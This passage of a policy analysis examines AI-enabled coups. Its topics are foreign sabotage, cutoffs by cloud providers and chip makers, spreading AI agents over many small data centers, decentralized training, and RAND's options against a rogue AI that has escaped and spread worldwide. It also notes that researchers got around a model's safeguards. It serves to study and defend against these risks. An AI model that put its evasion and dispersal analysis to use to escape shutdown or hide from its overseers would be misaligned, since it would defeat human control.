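0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25,

so Delaney puts the chance that sabotage or the threat of it slows American AI by at least six months at about 25%. These are one author's judgments, not measurements. Lowering each by ten percentage points gives 15%, and raising each by ten gives 39%.

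His definitions don't quite fit that conclusion. The second premise already includes a six-month delay, so the first two premises alone imply a 42% chance that Chinese attacks cause such a delay, whatever the United States does next. The 25% is the chance that the United States also gives in, and it excludes cases in which the threat alone succeeds and China never attacks.

The likelihood also depends heavily on the type of attack. One commenter on the review thought there was a 95% chance that China would use milder methods such as cyberattacks, but only a 20% chance of direct strikes. Another doubted that elderly party leaders would ever be convinced enough of the threat from superintelligence to risk a war over it.

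### Would a foreign state do this to stop a coup?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a rival to attack because it fears for its own survival. A coup would create that fear only if the person seizing power had AI far beyond anyone else's, and a rival would fear such AI even without a coup. A general who used 100,000 AI agents running on models that other countries could match would give Beijing or Moscow little reason to feel threatened.

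Foreign governments sometimes intervene in a neighbour's crisis. In January 2017 a group of West African states sent troops into the Gambia after President Yahya Jammeh refused to accept his election defeat, and he left the country. When soldiers overthrew the president of Niger in 2023, the same group threatened to use force but never did. Niger is much larger than the Gambia and has a stronger army, and intervening in the United States or China would be harder still.

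Some governments might prefer the new ruler. In 1953 the United States and Britain helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, and the shah they supported ruled for another 25 years. A power seeker could offer trade, territory or the end of an alliance in exchange for being left alone. A rival might also welcome internal conflict that kept a powerful country occupied.

If the country had nuclear weapons, outside intervention would be much more dangerous. A successful power seeker would gain control of them and would see any state that had bombed his data centers as an enemy. During the coup, it might be unclear who had authority over the weapons, and officers who detected an unidentified missile might have only minutes to decide what it was. A state already fighting for its survival, as Ukraine was, might accept that danger, but few others would do so to protect constitutional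 government in another country.

A foreign strike might help the power seeker. A head of state who had planned to fake a foreign attack to claim emergency powers, as in the scenario from Davidson and colleagues, would have a real attack to cite. Undecided officers might rally to him, and he could call his opponents traitors.

### Strikes for the attacker's own reasons

A state might still attack during a coup for reasons other than helping the coup's victims. It might fear that a ruler unrestrained by parliament or courts would use AI more recklessly abroad. Hendrycks and Khoja think even his country's allies would have reason to worry if he let AI systems design their successors without human oversight. A rival that had prepared sabotage years earlier might decide that the confusion of a coup was the best time to use it.

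Such an attack would probably aim at the campuses where developers train the most advanced models, because those matter most to a rival state. The power seeker could be running his agents at a medium-sized site elsewhere. The attack could also shut down systems that loyal troops were using.

MIRI's objection that sabotage only delays a project is strong in a race that lasts for years, but a few days without computers could ruin a coup that depended on real-time surveillance or on steering hacked weapons. The greater difficulty in sabotaging a coup is the number of possible sites, since someone in control of a company like Google could use any of a dozen campuses.

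A foreign government could also try to deter a coup by threatening to strike. MIRI lists seven conditions a threat must meet to deter anyone. The comments on the right apply these conditions to a foreign threat against a coup, a case MIRI doesn't discuss.

| Condition, according to MIRI | A foreign threat against a coup |
|---|---|
| Nobody can do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line | A plotter can use existing models, so a red line about new AI projects may not affect him |
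| The threatening state can see when someone crosses the line | Soldiers in the streets are easy to see, but hidden loyalties in AI systems are not |
| It can explain the line clearly | A president who breaks the law gradually can claim at each step that he is acting lawfully |
| It has the means to carry out the threat | Good against a single known campus, poor against many possible sites |
| It has the will to carry it out | Doubtful unless its own security is at risk |
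| The threatened cost is greater than the expected gain | Plotters already risk prison or death, so the threat matters mainly by making failure more likely |
| The other side weighs costs and benefits | One ambitious person may do this worse than a government would |

A threat like this would probably be too uncertain to put off a determined power seeker. It might have more effect on the people around him, such as an AI company's executives, who would have to consider whether their data centers could become targets.

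### Protection against foreign attack

The measures that protect data centers from a foreign state can also protect them from opponents of a coup at home. If the United States followed Mazarr's advice to disperse, conceal and defend its AI computing, a governor or a divided army would also find the sites harder to identify and shut down. Wildeford and Delaney mention the option of hiding from an enemy how advanced American AI is, which could also keep Congress and the public from finding out.

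MAIM's recommendations mostly have the opposite effect. Inspectors who could tell what a data center was doing might notice something wrong before a coup began, and police or soldiers could enter an unfortified site more easily. But the United States would be more exposed to foreign sabotage, and few American officials are likely to accept that to prevent a coup.

Foreign intelligence agencies might help more by sharing what they know. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that agencies need little excuse to spy on other countries' AI, so one of them could find evidence of a plot before that country's own authorities do. Passing it to a legislature, a newspaper or a loyal general would be much cheaper and safer than a missile strike. In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States published much of what it knew about the Russian plans. Russia invaded anyway, and even some allied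 governments had not believed the warnings. Americans would probably be even slower to believe a warning from China that their own president was planning a coup.

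## Can cloud providers and host governments cut off rented computing?

A government that would never bomb a foreign power seeker's data centers might still stop him from renting computers in its territory, and a cloud company might close his account. Companies and governments have cut off several users since 2025. None of these cutoffs happened during a coup, but they give some idea of how fast a cutoff works and how easily the target finds another supplier.

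### Five places to cut someone off

People rent AI mainly by sending requests to a model that an AI company runs, or by renting accelerators from a cloud company and running a copy of a model themselves. Users who only send requests can lose service if either the AI company or the owner of its machines refuses to continue. Running their own copy frees them from needing the AI company's permission, but they still need the cloud company's.

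| What stops | Who controls it | What the user still has |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud account | The cloud company | Anything he has copied elsewhere |
| Access to a model | The AI company, or a cloud company that resells the model | Other companies' models, and open-weight ones |
| Cloud region | The cloud company and the government of the country where the buildings stand | Work running in other regions |
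| Network link | Telephone, cable and satellite companies | Computers that still run but can't reach anyone outside |
| Chip supply | Chip makers, and governments that license exports | Every chip already delivered |

A company can close an account or switch off a model in minutes, because it only has to change its own software. Refusing to sell chips takes much longer to have an effect. A customer's existing accelerators keep working for years, so an export ban would hardly affect a coup that lasts a month.

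### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store and process the phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, on August 15, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review. It hired a law firm to conduct the review and said its terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

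Microsoft cut off some services to the Israeli defence ministry on September 25, according to Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025). In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands, and had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft continued to help protect Israel against cyberattacks.

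Microsoft spent most of the fifty days between the article and the announcement finding out what had happened. It reviewed its own financial records, internal documents and messages, but not the unit's data, because it promises customers not to read their data in such an investigation. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get.

A cloud company may therefore not know that a customer is misusing its machines until someone else points it out. Companies that run models for their customers can see more. Anthropic retains Fable 5 customer data for 30 days to detect misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). But if a power seeker ran his own copy of a model on rented accelerators, the provider would, as with Unit 8200, know how many machines he was using and perhaps very little else.

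The unit also had plenty of time to prepare. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that it planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered a request for comment, so it is unclear whether the data went there. Recorded phone calls need only ordinary storage, which is much easier to find than accelerators.

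### The US order that took Anthropic's best models offline

The US government showed in June 2026 that a cutoff can happen within hours. On June 9 Anthropic released a new model in two versions: Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations to use in cyber defence, and Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, for the general public. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

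At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an order to keep both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to quickly verify its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone that night. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* covers Bloomberg's report on the letter.

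Anthropic thought the order was a misunderstanding. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that several of the company's weaker models and its competitors' models could find the same flaws. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique over 99% of the time. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the order.

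Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, but these were less capable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the new models had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. According to Balents' *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (2026), some demand moved to open-weight Chinese models, which is the opposite of what the government wanted.

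The order had a doubtful legal basis. The Commerce Department used its power over exports, but it had long held that letting a foreigner use cloud software over the internet is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists three department opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In June, Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over such access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is a stretch to treat a model's answers as a release of the technology, because a user sees only those answers and never the model's weights or source code.

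A customer sued on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later. A senior Commerce official later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and none needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). One department could therefore cut off worldwide access to a leading AI model for almost three weeks, using a legal theory that no court had approved.

A president attempting a coup could send the same kind of letter to deprive his opponents of AI. He might not need to single them out, since an order about foreigners also cut Americans off from the models. The letter would work less well against a company leader attempting a coup. Anthropic kept its weights and chips, and by its account the order still let its American employees run the models. To stop the company itself from running them, the government would have had to shut down the machines.

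### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic was also the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, and it had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use, but Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute led officials to threaten the company with the Defense Production Act. The two uses Anthropic refused are also the ones that someone trying to rule without human supporters would need most.

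A customer can also cut off its supplier. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company six months to hand its work over to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). On March 3 he labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days.

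Two courts then reached different results, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. On August 27 a federal judge in California ruled that the label was unlawful under one of them. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which it would hardly have done if it feared sabotage. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. It accepted that Anthropic meant well but thought the company's motives didn't matter.

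The appeals court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also told the Pentagon that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that officials feared soldiers could die if the model refused to help during a mission. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on November 18, but Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thought the court would probably grant the request.

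If the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic stands, it may weaken AI companies' ability to obstruct a coup. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that the government could now label a software company a supply chain risk just because it can cut off customers who don't pay. A president could use that power to remove suppliers who might refuse him, years before he tried anything unlawful. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials warned the court that AI companies would become reluctant to build in safeguards.

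The dispute is somewhat encouraging because the Pentagon allowed six months to replace one company's models, even though the president and the defence secretary backed the change. A president who suddenly needed AI for mass surveillance, and whose only supplier refused, might have to wait a long time. But he would need only one willing company with a good enough model, and a company that wanted the contract would have good reason to agree.

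### Starlink in Ukraine

Russian troops' loss of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is the best evidence of what happens when fighting forces suddenly lose a service they depend on. The troops lost a network link, but their computers were not affected.

Both armies in Ukraine used Starlink. Russia had smuggled in thousands of terminals and had begun attaching some to drones, which made the drones hard to jam and let operators steer them in real time. In January 2026, after an attack on a passenger train, Ukraine asked SpaceX for help. By January 31, Starlink was blocking any terminal in Ukraine that moved faster than 90 km/h, according to The Insider. The speed limit hampered drones but not soldiers using terminals in trenches.

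Ukraine then made a list of its own terminals. The defence minister announced on February 2 that every unregistered terminal would lose service, and on February 5 SpaceX cut them off. According to OSW (2026), a Polish government-funded research institute, the cutoff came about a week after the first speed limit and caused the Ukrainian army few problems because most of its users had registered in time.

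How much the Starlink cutoff hurt Russia is less certain, since most of the evidence comes from Ukraine. UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working* reported that an adviser to the defence minister called it a catastrophe for Russian command and said that assaults had stopped. A source in the Ukrainian General Staff was more cautious, describing fewer attacks in some areas. OSW wrote that Russian units had to use older communications for several days, which some sources said limited their activity.

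Ukraine used the confusion to counterattack and improve its positions, according to Euromaidan Press' *Almost all Russian coordination relied on illicit Starlink* (2026). By February 9 the same Ukrainian adviser was reporting that Russia had begun sending large numbers of its own satellite terminals to the front. But ten days later a Ukrainian officer told Post (2026), in *‘Don’t believe in fairy tales’*, that Russian drone pilots were passing information by radio, which he could listen in on. He expected the Russians to recover because they had alternatives and only needed time to expand them.

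Two weeks of poor communications was a setback in a war that had lasted four years, but it could be decisive in a coup, because power seekers often have only a day or two to persuade the rest of the army that they have won. If their AI ran in a distant data center and reached their troops through one company's satellites, that company could disrupt the coup by cutting off service, even if the data center kept running, although drones that need no link would keep flying.

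SpaceX could cut off one army and keep serving the other because each terminal has its own identity and Ukraine had a few days to register its users. Anthropic had a few hours and no such list, so everyone lost access. Opponents of a coup who wanted loyal troops to keep their AI would need to know beforehand which accounts belonged to whom. In Ukraine the government drew up the list, but if the head of state were the one seizing power, his government would leave his opponents off it.

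SpaceX also made the final decision. A company leader who owned the network would be in a very different position from its customers. SpaceX's own AI business is one of the users of Colossus 2.

### When the computers are in another country

Microsoft itself acted against Unit 8200. Dutch courts and police could in principle have acted too, because some of the Israeli data was in the Netherlands, and data centers are subject to the laws of the country they are in, whoever owns them.

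Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) examines the risks to the United States of relying on data centers abroad. In May 2025, the United States agreed to support large AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The host government may be able to make a company hand over data or change how it operates. If American companies come to depend on foreign sites, the host could also use the sites as leverage in a diplomatic dispute. Leaving would be slow because data centers are so expensive to replace.

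The Brookings paper is the first in a series, so it describes these risks without estimating how likely they are. Google's charitable arm funds the project, and Google itself builds such sites. The paper is mainly about developing frontier models and doesn't discuss coups.

Running AI agents in foreign data centers could either protect a power seeker or leave him vulnerable. Suppose an American company leader ran his agents at Stargate UAE. The first 200 MW there would be enough for 100,000 ordinary agents, and the FBI could not raid the building. The UAE could shut it down, but it might prefer to bargain with him. American officials would have to persuade the UAE to act, perhaps by threatening to stop exports of the chips it needs for the rest of the campus. That threat would be less effective if the company leader looked likely to win.

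The ruler of a small country might run his government's AI in American or Chinese data centers. If the provider or the host government decided to cut off the service, his police could not stop them, even if they controlled every building in his own country.

Wealthier countries also have this problem. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, urges Australia to find out which of its defence and intelligence systems depend on foreign-owned commercial computing. It warns that a government can build classified systems so deeply into one company's cloud that it can't move them in a crisis. If an Australian general used those systems to plan a coup, both he and the officers trying to stop him would depend on the company's cooperation.

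### Chips that report their location

Governments can refuse to sell someone chips, but they have less control over chips that person already has. Smuggling makes this worse. Brookings notes that an H100 is small enough to smuggle, whereas some other AI chips, such as Cerebras's very large ones, would be much harder to steal.

The Chip Security Act, which US Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way to confirm their location, and would require exporters to report any that end up in the wrong place. It is meant to stop chips from reaching China illegally.

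The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a code that only it can produce. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message left, the signal took 5 milliseconds each way on average. Light travels at about 300,000 km per second, so the chip can't be farther away than

300,000 × 0.005 = 1,500 km.

The real distance would be shorter, because signals travel more slowly through fibre and lose time in network equipment. A quick reply therefore proves the chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the network is slow. Replies to several servers can narrow the area further. This can show roughly which country a chip is in, but not which building it is in or what it is doing.

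Such checks would do little to stop a company leader or a head of state, whose data centers are legal and easy to find. They might help against an outside group or a small state that had bought smuggled chips.

Disabling chips remotely would be far more powerful, because officials could stop a power seeker's machines at every site at once, without sending police or persuading a foreign host. But accelerators run without their maker's help, unlike Starlink terminals, which need SpaceX's satellites. Chip makers would have to create that dependence, for example by building chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence. Nvidia opposes such controls. In August 2025, after Chinese regulators questioned it about suspected back doors, it said its chips had no "kill switches" and should not have them. It later announced optional software that lets data center operators track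 their own chips, including their location, but a power seeker could choose not to install it.

A remote switch could also be abused. A president who controlled it could turn off the computers of every company, newspaper and state government that opposed him while keeping his own running. Requiring approval from several independent people, such as a judge and the leaders of both parties in the legislature, would make the switch safer but slower to use.

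### Who could be cut off in a coup?

An outside group that rents its computing is the easiest to stop once its provider recognises it. But the provider might not notice the group for weeks, as the use of Microsoft's Azure by Israel's Unit 8200 suggests, or the group might avoid renting by running open-weight models on its own machines. A general whose AI runs on the ministry's account can also be cut off, because the ministry or its supplier can close the account, though he could respond by sending soldiers to the data center.

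A ruler whose country has little computing of its own depends on foreign companies and their governments. He could look for another supplier. The newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that the June order gave countries a strong reason to build their own models or turn to less restrictive partners. China might be glad to supply him if the United States refused. Switching suppliers would take time, though, and he might not have much.

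AI companies that rent their chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, could be cut off by the cloud providers that own them. These providers have strong reasons to stay on good terms with the government, and they could take back their chips by closing one customer's account. A company leader who turned against the state might try to hide what his agents were doing, and if he rented from several providers, he would lose only part of his computing power when one of them acted alone.

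The leader of a company that owns its data centers, such as Google or Meta, doesn't depend on a cloud provider. A US president is also hard to cut off, even though the government rents much of its computing. Companies could refuse to serve him, and some employees probably would, but he can threaten the companies with prosecution, replace them with a rival or try to take over their machines. A refusal would hurt him most if several companies refused together when he needed their AI within days.

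## Can the work be spread over many sites?

A power seeker could go beyond renting from several cloud companies by spreading his agents across a hundred small data centers, so that opponents would have to find and stop most of them. Inference is easy to spread this way because copies of a model can run without contacting each other, but training is harder because all the chips are changing the same model.

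### What it takes to run one copy

A server built for AI usually holds eight accelerators. It keeps a copy of the model's weights in their memory and uses it to answer many requests at once. A server in another city can hold an identical copy and answer other requests independently. Vox reports that Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centers.

The smallest useful site is therefore one that can hold a single copy. The memory needed for the weights is the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the model) multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Developers often use 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, but a finished model usually still works well after they round the numbers to 8 bits or even 4. Mistral (2026), a French AI company, lists its open-weight model Mistral Large 4 at 1.05 trillion parameters. At 4 bits, or half a byte, the model needs

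1.05 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 525 GB.

Mistral Large 4 needs 1,050 GB of memory at 8 bits and 2,100 GB at 16 bits. The cloud company Vultr lists 1,440 GB for its option with Nvidia's B200 accelerators, which matches eight accelerators with 180 GB each. One such server could hold the model at 4 or 8 bits. At 4 bits, the server would have 915 GB left for the memory the model needs to keep track of requests in progress.

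The recommended setups for an earlier Mistral model with 675 billion parameters fit this rule. *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide for users of vLLM, a popular program for running models, recommends eight accelerators for the 8-bit version and four newer ones for the 4-bit version. It also advises using the 8-bit version for requests longer than about 64,000 tokens, because the 4-bit version performs worse on them. Agents often work with records that long, so a power seeker might not be able to use the smallest setup.

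Mistral Large 4 uses only 52 billion of its parameters for each token. The server has to hold all the parameters in memory but does relatively little arithmetic, so a single machine can run the model at a useful speed. The leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their best models, but a model five times as large as Mistral Large 4, stored at 4 bits per parameter, would still fit in a very small site of two or three servers.

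### A hundred small sites

One of the estimates given earlier for 100,000 AI workers was 125,000 accelerators drawing about 190 MW, based on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per worker. If the power seeker divided them equally among 100 sites, each would have

125,000 ÷ 100 = 1,250 accelerators and 190 MW ÷ 100 = 1.9 MW.

That is about 156 servers per site. Each server would draw about 12 kW, including its share of the cooling, so the power seeker could put one in each rack of an ordinary data center without installing liquid cooling. A 2 MW site is far below the size that Epoch AI's researchers can reliably find, and below the 75 MW at which Texas requires shutoff equipment. With today's models, 100,000 agents would probably need 2,000 to 50,000 accelerators, or 20 to 500 at each site.

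Spreading out the accelerators doesn't reduce how many he needs or how much power they use. Epoch AI puts the price of a rack of 72 accelerators at about $3 million, so 125,000 would cost about $5.2 billion. Few people could buy that many without the backing of a company or government, and the seller would know about the order. He might even need more, because the highest estimates of model speed assume racks of 72 accelerators working together, and separate servers of eight may be less efficient.

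The sites could exchange text over ordinary internet connections. If each of a site's 1,250 accelerators generates 5,900 tokens a second, the estimate for short requests, and each token takes about four bytes, the site sends out about 240 megabits a second. If it also receives eight tokens for every one it generates, the total is about 2 gigabits a second, well within the capacity of a 10-gigabit business connection. Copying the 525 GB of weights to a new site over that connection would take about seven minutes. Video from a country's cameras would need much more capacity, so the power seeker might have to process it near the cameras.

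### How much protection would this give?

Suppose opponents have an even chance of stopping any given site in time. A power seeker with one campus is then equally likely to keep all his computers or lose them all. If he has 100 sites and each one's fate is independent of the others, he has a 96% chance of keeping between 40 and 60 of them. Spreading out therefore helps him if he can manage with 40% of his agents, but hurts him if he needs 80%. To be fairly sure of having 125,000 accelerators left, he would have to start with more than 300,000.

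The sites probably wouldn't fail independently, because many could share an owner. If the 100 rooms belong to three cloud companies, opponents need to persuade only those three. Renting from 100 separate owners would avoid this, but any of them could become suspicious and report him.

More sites also mean more staff. Keeping one technician on duty at all hours takes about five people, so 100 sites would need nearly 500. Remote management could reduce that number, and most of the staff wouldn't know what the machines were for. But an AI-enabled coup is attractive because it needs few human supporters, and any of these people could notice something odd or switch off a rack. They might also copy the model weights. A power seeker who relies on having better AI than anyone else would be storing it in 100 places, though encryption would make theft harder.

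To work together, the agents also need shared records, instructions and a way to avoid duplicating work. If all of that runs on one server, stopping that server could disrupt the other 99 sites without anyone entering them. A competent engineer would keep spare copies, but the sites would still depend on the networks between them. A site cut off from the others could finish the work it already had, such as analysing documents, but couldn't steer anything elsewhere.

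Spreading the work over many sites would be easiest for an executive at a company like Google, whose staff already manage the connections between its campuses, or for a head of state who could order companies to provide the sites. A general or an outside group would have to arrange for sites secretly with strangers.

### Why training is harder to spread

During training, the chips process a batch of text, work out a small improvement to the weights and share it before starting the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that this happens several times a second. Very fast cables carry the updates inside one building, but over ordinary connections the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting for them.

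Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) illustrates the problem with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Its training took about 235,000 updates. If each participant had a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, one exchange of updates would take

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days.

The 2 is there because every participant must both send and receive. All 235,000 exchanges would take about 5,000 years.

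DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. Each site starts with a full copy of the model and trains it alone for a set number of steps. The sites then average their changes, update their copies with the average and begin another round. With 500 steps per round, the 5,000 years become ten. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 32 cuts that to about 15 months, and a 10-gigabit business connection would cut it to about three days. So if 100 small data centers tried to train such a model together, their connections might not be the main obstacle.

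But the sites' copies of the model drift apart while they train separately. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the longer sites go between exchanging updates, the worse the result, because the averaged update is less like the one that constant contact would have produced. Training also becomes less efficient as sites are added. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the computing. Extrapolating from this, it calculated that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single site for the same result. By the same method, 100 sites would need about two and a half times as much. Epoch AI calls its extrapolation naive, and nobody has tested it at that scale.

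Some stages of training are easier to spread over many sites. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. Producing the attempts is inference, so distant machines can do it with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train its INTELLECT-2 model, and producing the attempts took four times as much computing as updating the model. As developers rely more on reinforcement learning, they can do a larger share of training at scattered sites.

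### What has training across sites achieved?

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centers from communities that train models together over the internet. The companies are far ahead. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several buildings, probably close together, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 km apart.

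Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a hypothetical 10 GW training run, about 100 times larger than the biggest at the time, spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites are beside gas power plants with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of private fibre connects them in a ring. The run would train a model with 72 trillion parameters over 100 days, updating it 1.8 million times, or about once every five seconds.

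The researchers wanted the exchanges between sites to add no more than 5% to the training time, which allows about a quarter of a second per exchange. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre. Sending the updates takes about 190 milliseconds more if each link carries 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) a second. That is 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

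For these figures, the researchers assumed that each site's own chips would work together smoothly. They didn't claim that those particular power plants would supply data centers. They also noted that spreading the work over many sites adds connections that can fail, complicates the software, and requires permits from many local authorities. They expect companies to prefer single campuses until they need about 10 GW.

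A run like this would be hard to stop by attacking one site but not hard to find, because its smallest site would draw about 300 MW, more than Huawei's Horinger campus. The researchers mention that a run could use more than 1,000 sites, but they think this would require different methods and bring little benefit, "except perhaps for concealing them."

Training over the public internet is easier to conceal but much smaller in scale. At the end of 2025, the largest completed models trained this way had between 8 billion and 40 billion parameters. Epoch AI estimated that they used about a thousandth of the computing that went into the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. One of them, INTELLECT-1, performed about as well as a small conventional model trained with a similar amount of computing. A model with 72 billion parameters was still being trained, on the largest such network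 that Epoch AI found. That network delivered about as much computing as 1,500 H100s running at 30% of their rated speed.

Internet training runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, the two would meet in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen, because the networks would have to attract enormous numbers of chips. Based on comparisons with Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, and with the machines that run Bitcoin, it estimated that internet training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. The low end would allow a model of GPT-4's generation, and the high end one trained with a whole gigawatt campus. Epoch AI also notes that its optimism about the technology depends on combining methods that developers haven't yet combined at scale.

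A power seeker may not need to spread out training. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 accelerators in its own European data centers, according to The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*. By Epoch AI's figures for similar hardware, 3,800 accelerators would draw about 10 MW. Mistral claims only that the model competes with the best open-weight models, so training at this scale isn't a way to get far ahead of everyone else.

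### RAND's paper on stopping an AI that is everywhere

If opponents couldn't identify the sites, they might consider measures that affect whole regions. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines three such measures against a hypothetical AI that has escaped human control, spread around the world and threatened to cause a catastrophe. It considers only measures that could have worldwide reach and that the United States could in theory carry out alone and quickly.

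**Nuclear explosions in space.** A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong enough pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The effect on computers is very uncertain, because buildings weaken the pulse. A metal-clad building with no windows would reduce it tenfold, and large data centers may be among the better protected buildings. The pulse could also destroy much of the electricity grid, which people would need to survive and fight back. Other nuclear powers would probably see the explosions as the start of a nuclear war.

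**Shutting down the internet** could stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies, but it wouldn't delete them. Vermeer looked at disrupting traffic routing, disrupting the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting the places where networks meet. Routing depends on many separate companies, a lot of them outside the United States. Interfering with website names would be more feasible, since American organisations run most of the central servers, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. He considers complete physical disconnection impossible in any reasonable time, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, along with satellites and private links. All three methods would also disrupt banks, emergency services and the military.

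**Using other AI systems.** One type of program would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. Another would find and delete the AI's copies. Vermeer thinks these are relatively more likely to work than the other measures, but they don't exist yet and could themselves escape control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, doubts in *Import AI 436* that a limited program could do this. He argues that it would have to be nearly as capable as the AI it was fighting, so its makers would need a trustworthy superintelligence of their own.

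Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be a reliable solution, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning with other countries beforehand. But he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centers, which he expects would do less collateral damage and carry less risk of nuclear retaliation where the targets are known. His findings therefore have little bearing on a power seeker with a few large campuses, and matter more for one who has hidden AI agents in small sites around the world.

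### How a human group's system would differ

Vermeer's imagined AI can survive without people to maintain it, but a power seeker's agents would run on machines that somebody bought or rented. Investigators could use the contracts, electricity bills and delivery records to find the sites, although collecting them could take weeks. A group that used hacked computers would leave fewer records, though the owners could disconnect the machines.

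Opponents of a coup don't have to delete every copy of the AI. Disrupting it for a few days might be enough, or they could arrest the people it works for. Most agents would be of little use to a leader in prison, unless he had told them to carry on without him or his allies still had access. A leader who planned for arrest would pose a problem much closer to the one in Vermeer's paper.

A power seeker is also trying to control a particular country, and his orders have to reach its ministries, police and soldiers. Opponents might only have to interrupt communications there, which is much easier than shutting down the whole internet. In January 2011 Egypt's government cut off nearly all internet access in the country for about five days during mass protests, though President Mubarak still resigned on February 11.

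In Egypt, though, the president ordered the shutdown and the protesters lost their connections. A head of state attempting a coup could do the same while keeping military networks running for himself, but a rogue AI wouldn't have the authority to order a shutdown.

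## What can be done with small computers and copied model weights?

Running 100,000 AI workers would take thousands of accelerators, even if they were split among a hundred small data centers. A power seeker could do without most of those accelerators if models small enough for a laptop or a single server were good enough for his purposes. He could also hide a copy of a frontier model from his opponents. How much either option would help depends on how far his model trails the best ones and on who else has a copy.

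### How far behind are the models anyone can run?

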